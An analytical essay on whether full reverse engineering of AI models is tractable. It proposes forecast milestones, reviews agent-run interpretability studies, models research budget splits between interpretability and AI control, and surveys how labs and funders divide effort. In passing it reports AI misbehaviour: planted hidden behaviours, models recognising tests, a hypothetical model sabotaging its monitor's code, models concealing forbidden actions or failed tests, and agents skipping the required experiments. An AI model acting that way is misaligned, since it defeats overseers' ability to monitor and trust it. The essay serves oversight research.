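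Researchers may never know for certain whether a limit was intrinsic, so some forecasts may have no outcome to score. For such cases, *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposes reciprocal scoring, which tests how well forecasters predict one another's judgements, including how informative they think a question is. Optimists could earn points for predicting how much sceptics would say a result should change their minds. This would show whether the sides understand each other, but forecasters could also score well by predicting a mistake they all share.

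### Eight proposed milestones

The milestones below are proposals for the two sides to argue over. Researchers have already named the goals behind five of them. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* names an interpretable GPT-1 and better scores on strict tests of explanations. ARC set the goal of matching random sampling on its AlgZoo models, and Google DeepMind's team suggested finding hidden goals and predicting the effects of changes to a prompt. The other three milestones are tests based on open questions from the mathematics and from experiments on model size.

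The thresholds, dates, judges and percentages are illustrative, and each side should substitute its own. The percentages assume that teams make a serious attempt. "Methodological" and "intrinsic" describe the limits on fully reverse engineering large models. The last column shows how someone who is 50% confident that those limits are methodological should change that estimate if the answer is yes or no.

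| Milestone | Test | Date and judge | Chance if methodological | Chance if intrinsic | Belief after yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fully explained model as good as GPT-1 | Judges pick 200 connections at random, and explanations of at least 90% of them pass experiments on the model | End of 2029; one judge from each side and a third chosen jointly | 30% | 5% | 86% / 42% |
| A high score on a strict test of faithfulness | For one behaviour of an ordinary model with at least a billion parameters, an explanation keeps half the performance under full causal scrubbing on new texts | End of 2028; a team that developed none of the methods | 40% | 10% | 80% / 40% |
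| Estimates that match sampling on AlgZoo | For most of the larger models, an estimate from the weights is as accurate as random sampling with equal computation | End of 2027; an outside team using the public models | 45% | 20% | 69% / 41% |
| Blind audits won with internal tools | In 40 models, half with a planted behaviour, internal tools raise the share found by 20 percentage points over the best outside tools, with no more false alarms | End of 2027; AISI or a similar body | 50% | 40% | 56% / 45% |
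| Better predictions in new situations | Forecasts made with internal tools have a Brier score at least a quarter lower than forecasts from transcripts alone | End of 2028; METR or a similar body | 40% | 20% | 67% / 43% |
| Explanation costs that fall as models grow | Explaining the same 20 behaviours equally well takes less labour and computing in the largest of four related models than in the smallest | End of 2029; a team outside the laboratories | 25% | 5% | 83% / 44% |
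| A proof that trained networks are hard to explain | Under standard assumptions, no fast method finds even approximate circuits in most networks that ordinary training produces | End of 2030; two complexity theorists, one chosen by each side | 2% | 15% | 12% / 54% |
| Rival explanations that experiments cannot separate | Five teams explain 20 behaviours. For at least half, two explanations pass every test, including new ones meant to separate them, but disagree on a safety question | End of 2029; one judge from each side and a third chosen jointly | 10% | 30% | 25% / 56% |

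The GPT-1 test uses connections picked at random because researchers could otherwise choose the clearest ones. Gao admits that random neurons and connections from OpenAI's sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. The test should also allow a model trained specifically to be interpretable, since Gao's plan depends on one.

A sceptic may think that intrinsic limits appear only in models much larger than GPT-1, and so might give the milestone a 15% chance even if the limits are intrinsic. That would reduce its likelihood ratio from 6 to 2, and success would raise a 50% belief only to 67%. Both sides should settle this before work starts, because a sceptic who raised the issue only after a success would seem to be changing the standard to dismiss it.

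Any score above zero on the strictest faithfulness tests would be new, but a score of 1% would be weak evidence that anyone can explain a large model. The proposed milestone therefore requires an explanation to achieve half the model's performance. It also uses texts the researchers have not seen, because they could otherwise adjust the explanation to fit the test.

Of the results listed here, success in blind audits should change each side's mind least, because a tool could find many planted behaviours even if full understanding is impossible. The audits are still on the list because they test pragmatic interpretability, which can be worth funding whichever side is right.

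A fair test of whether larger models take more effort to explain has to use the same tools on every model, or better tools could be mistaken for an effect of size. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reported that understanding a circuit already took people a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. If the effort rose with model size, that would be weak evidence of an intrinsic limit, because most optimists would expect it too. A fall would be surprising, but might happen if larger models had more cleanly organised features.

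A proof that trained networks are computationally hard to interpret would be much stronger evidence than the existing theorems, which concern worst cases. The lack of such a proof by 2030 would mean little, because mathematicians struggle to describe exactly which networks training produces. Even a proof might not apply to networks trained specially to be interpretable.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of different milestones can overstate the evidence. Success on the GPT-1 model and on causal scrubbing, for example, could come from the same discovery. If the two successes were independent, together they would raise a 50% belief to 96%, but if the first made the second almost certain, the belief would stay near the 86% justified by the first alone. The Forecasting Research Institute had the same problem because it did not know how its questions were correlated.

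Repeated failure would still matter. If well-funded teams missed the milestones for GPT-1, causal scrubbing and explanation costs, and these failures were independent, a 50% belief would fall to about 28%. The drop would be smaller to the extent that the failures shared a cause.

### When AI agents do the research

All these estimates depend on how much research people can do before the deadline, and AI agents could soon do far more of it. According to the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, general-purpose agents such as Claude Code can already look for a circuit in a model when a researcher asks, and running experiments had stopped being the bottleneck by 2025.

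Agents can also improve the tools. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes Claude's change to the encoder, the part of an SAE that computes which features are active. The new encoder refines its estimate over several rounds, similar to an older published method but simpler. The writer was surprised that it worked. Other variations, such as using more than three rounds, generally seemed to make the results worse. This kind of trial and error is slow for people and easy to automate, although a better SAE is not necessarily more useful.

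Automation makes it easier to tell a shortage of labour from an intrinsic limit. In the original example, the milestone had a 40% chance if the limits were methodological. If agents do enough extra work to raise that chance to 85%, while the chance under intrinsic limits stays at 5%, failure would lower a 50% belief that the limits are methodological to 14%, compared with 39% before. If a very large, competent effort failed, optimists could no longer blame a lack of researchers, but they could still argue that everyone was missing a key idea, especially if the agents had all tried variations on the same few methods.

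More labour does little to overcome some intrinsic limits. If each additional neuron in a circuit doubles the time needed to find it, a thousand times as much labour lets researchers find circuits only about ten neurons larger. More agents may just find more rival explanations, or explanations that only other agents can follow. Judges should therefore record how much labour and computing each attempt used, and whether a person or only an AI system could follow the result.

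### Checking the explanations that agents write

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 circuits with known answers. The circuits came from small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow short programs, such as one that counts how often a letter has appeared. The agent received the circuit and had to explain what each part did. It examined the part's activity, proposed an explanation, and tested it by changing the activity. If the test failed, the agent could try again, with a limit of three rounds.

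The best agents put 79% of the parts into the correct one of five categories, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common category. They also correctly described what 83% of the circuits did. Their detailed descriptions of individual parts were weaker, with a best average score of 0.59 out of 1. The circuits were tiny, with about two parts on average, and the agents did not have to find them.

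The stronger agents usually formed sensible hypotheses from what they observed but tested them less reliably. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 93% of its attempts, but its tests were less likely to settle the question. These failures look methodological because better software could fix many of the coding errors. Laboratories have also released more capable models since.

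Some right answers came without a proper experiment. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code 31 of the circuits without requiring it to follow their procedure. It identified the overall task as often as the agent that followed the procedure, but it tested its explanation by changing the model's activity in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it guessed from example inputs and outputs without loading the model.

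The agents ranked differently on a circuit that arose in ordinary training, which Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of the circuit's ten parts, and GPT-5.4 explained six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been best at describing the tasks in the artificial circuits, explained only one correctly. It often misidentified signals that accompanied the answer as its causes. One circuit is a small sample, but the result suggests that scores on artificial circuits may not predict performance on real ones.

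Real circuits are also harder to use as tests, because nobody knows the correct answer for certain. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's explanations of six circuits with those published by human experts. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, seemed competitive with the experts. But a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments of its own did about as well.

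Claude had also memorised at least one of the answers. Without running any experiments, it could list the parts of the well-known circuit that chooses the right name to finish a sentence, and say what they did. The researchers then replaced more and more of the experimental results for that circuit with scrambled data. Accuracy hardly fell until the scrambled share passed 70%, then dropped sharply. Memory alone cannot explain that drop, but either memory or skill at finding patterns in noisy data may explain why accuracy held up until then.

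Some of the experts' answers were doubtful. One paper had described an attention head as attending to the previous word or word fragment. When Haklay and colleagues checked this on 150 ordinary texts, the head gave the most attention to the previous word or fragment only 42% of the time. An agent could therefore lose points for correctly disagreeing with the published explanation.

Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a test that doesn't need an expert answer for comparison. If an agent says two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should make little difference to the model. The agent's groupings did better than random ones on average, but usually worse than the experts'. The test can show whether heads belong together, but not whether the agent has correctly described what they do.

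In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes more practical criteria. A good explanation should help an expert notice when a model has made a mistake, and a correction based on that explanation should fix the mistake. For example, a doctor might see from the explanation that a model had wrongly assumed a patient was typical of their age group. The paper is a research plan with no results yet, but its criteria have the advantage of counting a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer as a failure.

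*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that agents can rely entirely on tests of behaviour instead of looking inside a model. Judges of an interpretability milestone would therefore have to check whether the same agent did worse without tools for looking inside the model.

Mistaken approvals could undo much of what automation adds. Suppose agents raise the chance of success to 85% if the limits are methodological, but also write such plausible explanations that judges would wrongly announce a success 30% of the time if the limits were intrinsic. An announced success would then raise a 50% belief that the limits are methodological to 74%. If the rate of mistaken approval were 5%, the same announcement would raise that belief to 94%. Mixing in explanations known to be false, without telling the judges which they are, and counting how many pass would give an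 estimate of that rate in advance.

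## How to divide a research budget when tractability is unknown

Funders have to divide their money before most of these milestones come due, when they don't yet know whether anyone can fully reverse-engineer a large AI model. A simple budget model can illustrate how much that uncertainty should affect their decision. Its inputs are invented, so it is useful mainly for finding out which assumptions change the answer.

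### Two options and one unknown

Suppose a funder gives a share x of its budget to ambitious interpretability and the rest to AI control. Ambitious interpretability pays off only if its limits are methodological, which the funder thinks has probability p. Control pays off either way. The stakes are equal, and each doubling of the money spent on an option adds the same amount of value. The expected value is then

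V = p ln x + ln(1 − x).

At the best split, moving one more dollar between the options makes no difference, so p/x = 1/(1 − x). This gives

x = p/(1 + p).

A sceptic who thinks ambitious interpretability has a 10% chance of being solvable should give it 9% of the budget. Someone at 50% should give it 33%, and an optimist at 90% should give it 47%. The sceptic and the optimist differ by 80 percentage points on the probability but by only 38 on the budget. Even someone certain of success should give interpretability only half, because control is also useful and the first dollars spent on control do the most good.

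In the model, if the right probability is 50%, a funder who follows the sceptic needs a budget about 25% larger to do as well as one who chooses the best split. A funder who follows the optimist needs only 4% more. Spending too little on interpretability is the worse mistake here, but mostly because the model's logarithm makes the first dollars extremely valuable.

### Why returns might be logarithmic

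The best argument for a logarithm comes from ignorance about how hard a problem is. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, assumes that each problem has a threshold. Spending that reaches the threshold solves the problem completely, and spending less achieves nothing. If nobody knows the threshold even to within a factor of ten, he suggests spreading belief evenly over the plausible orders of magnitude. For a threshold somewhere between a and b, the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is

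ln(z/a) / ln(b/a).

Suppose full reverse engineering would cost between $10 million and $100 billion. Each tenfold increase in spending then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 7.5 points.

That calculation assumes the problem is soluble, but Cotton-Barratt notes that some problems will turn out to be impossible. If the funder starts with a 50% belief that this one is soluble, that belief should fall to 33% after the field spends $1 billion without success. The chance that the next doubling succeeds is then 5%, up from 3.8% for the first doubling, because the failure has ruled out the cheaper half of the range. But the next doubling costs $1 billion, compared with $10 million for the first, so the chance of success per dollar has fallen about 75-fold.

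The formula holds only within the plausible range. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task that includes a large, predictable cost, where spending less than that achieves nothing. Ambitious interpretability may be like this, since OpenAI's sparse models need far more computing power than dense ones. But the threshold is too pessimistic in some ways, because a partial explanation of a network can be useful.

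The argument applies less well to control, because much of that work may resemble engineering, where people repeat familiar kinds of tasks and can estimate the cost. Logarithmic returns to control are therefore a separate assumption, and a funder who expects steadier returns should give control a larger share of the budget than it gets in the model.

### When the right share is zero

A pure logarithm treats spending nothing on an option as infinitely bad. The model therefore gives some money to any option with any chance of working, however small. A more realistic version counts what other funders already spend. Let s be their spending on each of the two fields, as a multiple of this funder's budget. The value this funder adds is

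p ln(1 + x/s) + ln(1 + (1 − x)/s).

The first dollar for interpretability is worth p/s, and the last dollar for control is worth 1/(1 + s). Funding for interpretability should therefore start only if p is greater than s/(1 + s). Above that point, the best share of the budget for interpretability is (p(1 + s) − s)/(1 + p).

| Belief that limits are methodological | Share for ambitious interpretability, pure logarithm | Others spend a tenth of this budget on each field (s = 0.1) | Others spend as much as this whole budget on each field (s = 1) |
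|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| 25% | 20% | 14% | 0% |
| 50% | 33% | 30% | 0% |
| 75% | 43% | 41% | 29% |
| 90% | 47% | 47% | 42% |

Funding starts when belief in tractability reaches 9% if s is 0.1, and 50% if s is 1. A small funder should therefore often put everything into one field, while a large one should usually support both. Others have already paid for the most valuable early work, so the small funder can add money where the next dollar does most good, even if it is no more sceptical than the large one.

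Other funders rarely spend equally on both fields. Suppose they spend $30 million on ambitious interpretability and $10 million on control, and a new funder with $10 million puts p at 50%. The new funder wants interpretability to have a third of the total, but interpretability would have 60% even if the new funder gave it nothing, so all the new money should go to control. In a companion post, Cotton-Barratt argues more generally that funders should compare what happens with their investment to what would happen without it.

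### What an answer would be worth

Suppose the funder in the pure logarithmic model could learn whether the limits are methodological or intrinsic before dividing the money. If they are methodological, the funder would split the budget equally, for a value of 2 ln(1/2), or about −1.39. If they are intrinsic, the funder would give everything to control, for a value of 0. At p = 50%, the expected value with this information is therefore about −0.69, compared with −0.95 at best without it.

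Multiplying the budget by m adds 1.5 ln m to the expected value, because extra money always benefits control and benefits interpretability half the time. A budget about 19% larger would therefore close the gap of 0.26 between having the answer and not having it. A funder paying for the answer out of its existing budget should spend at most about 16% of it, because the remaining 84% would then do as well as the whole budget without the answer. Having the answer is worth a budget increase of about 20% to the sceptic at 10%, but only 4% to the optimist at 90%. The sceptic has more to gain because a surprising answer would raise interpretability's share from 9% to 50%.

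Real evidence is much weaker than a definite answer about tractability. For example, one milestone is a fully explained model as good as GPT-1. Under the likelihoods proposed earlier, knowing in advance whether it will be reached would be worth only about 1% of the budget to a funder who thinks there is a 50% chance that interpretability is tractable. Failure is the most likely result, and it would lower interpretability's share of the budget only from 33% to 30%.

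Holding back a large part of the budget until one milestone resolves is therefore hard to justify. A cheap test that bears directly on p can still be worth funding, especially for a sceptic. Ambitious research also produces some evidence about p, which the budget model leaves out.

### Deadlines and minimum team sizes

To include a deadline, the funder can replace p with the chance of success by that date. Two funders might both estimate this chance at 20%, one because progress looks slow and the other because the problem may be insoluble. Both should give ambitious interpretability 17% of the budget, but the first should spend it on speeding up research, for example with more computing power or AI agents to run experiments, and the second on testing whether the problem is soluble.

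A minimum team size can turn a small disagreement about tractability into a large one about funding. Suppose that s is 0.1 and that ambitious interpretability achieves nothing with less than 20% of the budget. A funder should then support it only if they think it has at least about an 18% chance of being tractable, compared with 9% without the minimum. A funder at 17% should give it nothing, while one at 19% should give it 20% of the budget, as should anyone else between 18% and 33%.

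Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, studied the same problem in science as a whole. He imagined chemists looking for the structure of an important molecule. X-ray photographs seemed more likely to work than building models by hand, so every chemist used X-rays. But only model-building could reveal the structure, so they never found it. Each chemist's choice was reasonable, but the group divided its labour badly because nobody built models.

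Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that the two methods would succeed with unlimited staff. If each chance rises quickly at first and then levels off, the best number of workers for the more promising method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k,

where N is the total number of workers and k measures how quickly the methods respond to extra staff. With 100 workers, k = 0.05 and chances of 60% and 20%, the better method should get 61 workers and the worse one 39. That raises the chance of finding the answer from 60% to 74%. If k is only 0.01, everyone should use the better method.

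Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass of researchers. In his formula for such methods, a team with a quarter of the researchers needed to reach a method's full potential achieves only about 16% of it. The community should pursue both methods if each can reach its full potential with less than half the workforce, but only the more promising one if each would need everyone. A lone researcher who switches to a neglected method achieves very little, so a whole laboratory may have to move at once.

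Nanda's team advises the next researcher to choose pragmatic work. That advice is compatible with Gao's case for full understanding if the ambitious programme already has a critical mass of researchers, but it could be wrong if the programme is just below that size.

Kitcher's formula doesn't apply directly to AI safety. He assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities and that the two methods cannot both succeed, which he says simplifies the algebra without changing the general conclusions. He also treats the methods as competing ways to reach the same answer, while control and interpretability serve different purposes.

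### A third option, and options that help each other

Pragmatic interpretability can be useful even if full reverse engineering is impossible. Suppose it has an 80% chance of being useful, and that returns to full reverse engineering, pragmatic interpretability and control are all logarithmic. Each option's best share of the budget is then proportional to its chance of being useful, with control's chance set to 1.

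| Belief that limits are methodological | Ambitious interpretability | Pragmatic interpretability | AI control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 42% | 53% |
| 50% | 22% | 35% | 43% |
| 90% | 33% | 30% | 37% |

The total for interpretability now ranges only from 47% to 63%, so sceptics and optimists disagree mainly about how to divide money within the field. Part of this result, however, comes from counting interpretability as two options. Control's total would also rise if the funder split it in two, even if the research stayed the same. The extra share is justified only if the new option has its own supply of valuable early work. If pragmatic and ambitious projects would use the same people to answer the same questions, the funder should count them as one option.

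Work on one option can also help another, as when probes serve as monitors in a control system. Suppose each dollar spent on ambitious interpretability does as much for control as 25 cents spent on control directly. The best share for ambitious interpretability then rises by a third at every level of belief, from 9% to 12% for the sceptic and from 33% to 44% for someone at 50%. The 25-cent figure is probably too high for attempts to explain a tiny network completely and may be too low for work on probes. Funders should therefore ask what each project would contribute to control if its main aim failed.

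Control can help interpretability in return by making it safer to use models that nobody understands yet, which gives researchers more time. If raising control funding by a given percentage helps the ambitious programme half as much as raising the programme's own funding by the same percentage, the programme's best share of the budget at p = 50% falls from 33% to 29%. The two effects move the best share in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either well enough to say which is larger.

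The model also adds the two benefits together. If success in either field would be enough to prevent a disaster, this sum counts some of the benefit twice. For example, independent chances of 60% and 50% add up to 110%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 80%. If safety requires success in both fields, adding the benefits undervalues a balanced budget.

### Several attempts at once, or one at a time

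A funder also has to decide how to spend interpretability's share. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a RAND Corporation study, Nelson (1959) recommends pursuing several approaches at once in the early, cheap stages of a project. The case for doing so is clearest when the advance sought is large, the best approach is very uncertain, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system.

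Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through an example from Nelson (1961) in which an air force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it reveals a poor design, which takes another $100 million and 50 months.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
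|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one, because the extra $10 million makes the air force less likely to have to finish a poor design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three at once is the best plan. Scherer added the last row because Nelson had not considered dropping a poor design and trying again. That plan is the cheapest, and it is the best overall if a month of delay costs less than about $0.5 million. A short deadline therefore favours trying several interpretability methods at the same time.

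The atomic bomb project is the best-known example. Scherer recounts that US authorities initially supported five ways of producing the material for a bomb and took four into production. The authorities' ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so choosing only one early on would have been risky.

In Nelson's example, though, every prototype eventually leads to a working aircraft, whereas interpretability methods could all fail for the same reason. If five independent attempts each have a 20% chance of success, there is a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. But suppose there is a 50% chance that the problem is insoluble, and each attempt has a 40% chance if it is soluble. Each attempt still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the five succeeds falls to 46%. No number of attempts can raise it above 50%, because trying more methods reduces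 the risk of relying on a bad one but not the risk that the problem is insoluble.

Ellerman (2003), in *Parallel Experimentation and Evolutionary Analogies*, gives arguments for concentrating a research budget and for splitting it across parallel projects. An advocate of concentration can argue that funding a project, unlike betting on a horse, can improve its chances. Ellerman replies that experts often see only a few steps ahead, and that parallel projects let people compare results directly. Interpretability researchers, for example, found out how weak sparse autoencoders were as detectors by testing them against linear probes on the same requests.

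A funder who can afford only one project at a time can sometimes do better by starting with a riskier project than with the safest-looking one. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, compares two technologies for making the same product, with an interest rate of 10% per period. One costs 15 to develop, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The other costs 20, takes two periods and has a 20% chance of saving 240, and otherwise saves nothing. Alone, the safer technology is worth 55.5 and the risky one 19.7. Yet the best plan that starts with the risky one is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for the best plan that starts with the safer one.

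The risky technology goes first because a big success would end the search, and a failure would leave the safer one available. Weitzman proves that the best order follows from each option's "reservation price", the guaranteed reward that would make a person indifferent between taking it and paying to investigate the option. The price is about 58 for the risky technology and 56 for the safer one. For a project that either fails or brings a reward R, with cost c, probability of success p and no discounting, the price is R − c/p. The rule is to investigate the option with the highest price next and to stop once a reward in hand is higher than every remaining price.

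This could justify an early attempt at full reverse engineering, but only under Weitzman's strict assumptions that the options are independent, that the searcher uses only the best result, and that there is time to try the others. A searcher who could develop only one technology should choose the safer one. A near deadline for AI safety similarly favors the safer option. Weitzman also notes that a modest project can be worth trying first if it yields some benefit while the search continues. Control and simple monitors do that by reducing risk in models that people already use.

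Weitzman's rule does not account for what one failure reveals about the next attempt. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that reservation prices still work for a large class of learning rules. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) studies the case closest to interpretability, in which an attempt may fail either because the approach is bad or because the problem is hard.

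Wu proves that researchers who know how hard a problem is should give each approach a fixed amount of effort and never return to it. If they don't know, they should alternate between new approaches and old ones. When a second approach fails, they have more reason to think the problem is hard, so the first approach may have failed only because it needed more time. Interpretability researchers have returned to studying neurons after years of work on sparse autoencoders, although better measurements were the main reason.

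Whether researchers should ever stop looking for new approaches depends on what "hard" means. If it means slow to solve, Wu shows that they should never stop. If it means impossible, there is a maximum number of approaches worth trying. For example, suppose the problem has a 50% chance of being soluble, each fair trial of an approach has a 30% chance of success if it is, and a trial costs 5% of what success would be worth. The researchers should give up after five failures, when their belief that the problem is soluble has fallen to 14%. This supports budgeting for new ideas but setting a limit in advance. Safety researchers should stop sooner than Wu's researchers, who have no other use for their effort, because they could work on control instead.

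### Combining experts' views

All these calculations require a probability, and the experts disagree about it. Suppose a funder trusts two experts equally, and one puts p at 10% while the other puts it at 90%. The funder could average the two estimates and use 50%, which gives ambitious interpretability 33% of the budget in the pure logarithmic model. Or the funder could give each expert half the budget to divide as they think best, which gives ambitious interpretability 28%.

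The second figure assumes that the experts ignore each other. If the optimist sees the sceptic putting money into control, the optimist can put nearly all of their half into interpretability. The sceptic can withdraw their small contribution to interpretability but cannot stop the optimist. Interpretability then gets 47% of the total, which is the share the optimist wanted. Separate budgets therefore do not always produce a compromise, and the funder may need to agree on the overall limits first.

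Averaging, however, rewards exaggeration. Suppose one of two experts on a panel thinks there is a 50% chance that interpretability is tractable, and so wants it to get 33% of the budget, while the other says 10%. If the first expert answers honestly, the average is 30% and interpretability gets 23%. If they answer 90% instead, the average rises to 50% and interpretability gets the 33% they wanted. Scoring forecasts on nearer milestones would discourage this, but it cannot directly check a belief about an intrinsic limit.

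The method of averaging matters most when an expert gives a very low probability. If two experts give probabilities of 2% and 50%, the ordinary average is 26%, but averaging the logarithms of their odds gives 12.5%. Interpretability's share of the budget is 21% with the first method and 11% with the second. The ordinary average suits a funder who thinks one of the two experts is right but doesn't know which. Averaging the log odds gives more weight to the sceptic's confidence, so the funder should ask whether the sceptic has evidence for it.

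A minimum team size strengthens the case for separate shares. Suppose three experts say 5% and a fourth says 50%. Their average is about 16%, just below the 18% needed to justify funding the smallest viable team in the earlier example, so the programme would get nothing. If each expert controlled a quarter of the budget, the fourth could fund a team. Funding it would be the worse choice if the average is right, but the three sceptics may share a mistake, particularly if they base their views on the same failed methods.

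Kitcher gives a historical reason to protect such minorities. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move the continents. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and Kitcher thinks science was better off because they did. He says the same of the chemist Joseph Priestley, who defended the phlogiston theory of burning long after most chemists had abandoned it. Priestley was wrong, so the argument is only that a small dissenting effort can be worth supporting, not that dissenters are usually right.

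Averaging experts' probabilities works best when they have different evidence about the same question, but makes little sense when they have different goals. Hilton wants to predict rare failures and Gao wants to understand how networks compute, so an average of their probabilities would not describe the chance of achieving either goal. The funder has to decide how much each goal matters and then ask experts how likely each is to be achieved. It could use the averages for each goal to set most of the budget, and guarantee funding for one viable team pursuing a serious minority view for a fixed period. It would then decide whether to keep funding the team based on milestones agreed in advance.

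## How laboratories and funders have divided their effort

Each laboratory decides how to divide its own money, and laboratories rarely publish what they spend on interpretability or AI control. The best available guide to how they divide their effort is what their teams say they work on. By the end of 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both moved away from full reverse engineering.

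### What Google DeepMind's team does now

Google DeepMind's team announced its change in direction in December 2025, after disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Eight people signed the announcement, which gives a rough idea of the team's size. Google DeepMind says the team now works on problems that stand directly between today's AI and a good outcome, and picks those that suit its members' skills.

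One such problem is explaining why a model did something harmful. Suppose a model adds a security hole to the code that monitors it. The team wants to know whether the model was scheming or confused, because the company should respond very differently to each. The team needs only enough evidence to explain one action by one model, which is a much smaller task than proving that the model is safe in general.

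Some of the team's work doesn't involve looking inside a model. The team had language models search the transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro's training for odd behaviour, which turned up unusual displays of emotion and signs that the model recognised tests. A headcount would probably include these researchers under interpretability, even though they were studying what the model wrote. Staff numbers can therefore overstate how much effort goes into explaining models from the inside.

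### Anthropic's turn towards urgent work

Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused on a long-term plan to split models into understandable components and describe how they work together to produce behaviour. Over the previous year it had shifted substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Eighteen months from then is June 2028, so the new plan covers all of 2027, the year by which Amodei wants interpretability to detect most model problems.

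Lindsey's main reason is that safety work already needs interpretability. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so it has become more urgent to improve, test and deploy white-box monitors, which inspect a model's activations.

Investigations of real incidents also create demand, including attacks on computer systems and attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions. The company has to find the cause of each incident and explain it clearly to the public. A complete account of the network might eventually do this better, but it would arrive too late for an investigation already under way.

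Anthropic also wants to predict what its training will do. According to Lindsey, alignment training often generalises poorly, and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For example, a model trained to admit mistakes in conversation might still hide a failed test when it writes code. Behavioural tests can reveal this gap only if someone thinks to test the model on coding. If researchers could see what the training had changed inside the model, they might predict the gap.

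The team's new programme, which follows from these needs, includes monitoring for misalignment that a model does not express in words, tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, and basic research on how models think and generalise.

The last of these keeps part of the old programme. The team still does basic science, but now describes a model's thinking at several levels of abstraction instead of concentrating on its smallest components. The global workspace paper of July 2026 seems to fit this approach because it describes a broad division within the model without tracing every circuit.

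Research on components also continues in Anthropic's fellowship programme. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in models that had received extra training with the same neuron in the original model. This helped them find the neurons behind the new behaviour. They also studied "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead, and examining the neurons helped them see how.

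That finding is useful to any developer who relies on unlearning, and it came from the kind of detailed study the old programme favoured. It suggests that a team can study components closely and still produce results within 6 to 18 months. It doesn't show that full reverse engineering would work, because the researchers needed to understand only the changes relevant to one question.

### OpenAI and Goodfire

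OpenAI has supported both long-term and short-term work. Gao and colleagues' sparse models were a step towards full understanding. In autumn 2026 the company also brought in outside interpretability researchers to work on more immediate problems.

Before the arrangement, OpenAI had tried to acquire Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. Goodfire reportedly turned down an acquisition because it thought it could do more good another way.

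On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would examine OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring systems. The others were METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. According to the terms quoted in the newsletter article *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own software to analyse the models' internals. The researchers will mainly monitor and debug training runs and help with alignment.

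The other assessors' work is closer to what AI control needs. Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. It is sending six people for four months, about two person-years of work. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including problems that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a separate test of the monitors. OpenAI is therefore addressing both internals and safeguards, but the published terms do not state how much money goes to each.

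Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers and publish some of them. Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help with interpretability but says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also argues that the programme as a whole falls short of Altman's pledge in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

As with Anthropic's case studies, outsiders can judge how much interpretability contributed only if Goodfire publishes its failures as well as its successes.

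### Foundations, governments and investors

Philanthropic and public funders have mostly supported interpretability as part of broader safety programmes. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety and planned to give about $40 million over five months. The areas included several kinds of interpretability as well as tests of control measures.

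An open call like this lets a funder support both sides without first settling their dispute. But it also gives applicants a lot of influence over how the money is split. If ten strong interpretability teams apply and only two strong control teams do, most of the money may go to interpretability even if the funder rates control more highly. The funder's actual split can therefore be seen only in its grants, because the list of areas shows just what it was willing to support.

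AISI launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million (about $20 million) and offered grants of up to £1 million. The project's partners included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Pooling money makes larger programmes possible, but several funders then depend on one selection process, and a promising project that it rejects may have fewer other sources of funding.

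The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, has urged the US government to speed up interpretability research to strengthen the country's technological leadership. Even tools that make AI systems only somewhat more reliable could give American companies an advantage, so this argument does not depend on full reverse engineering.

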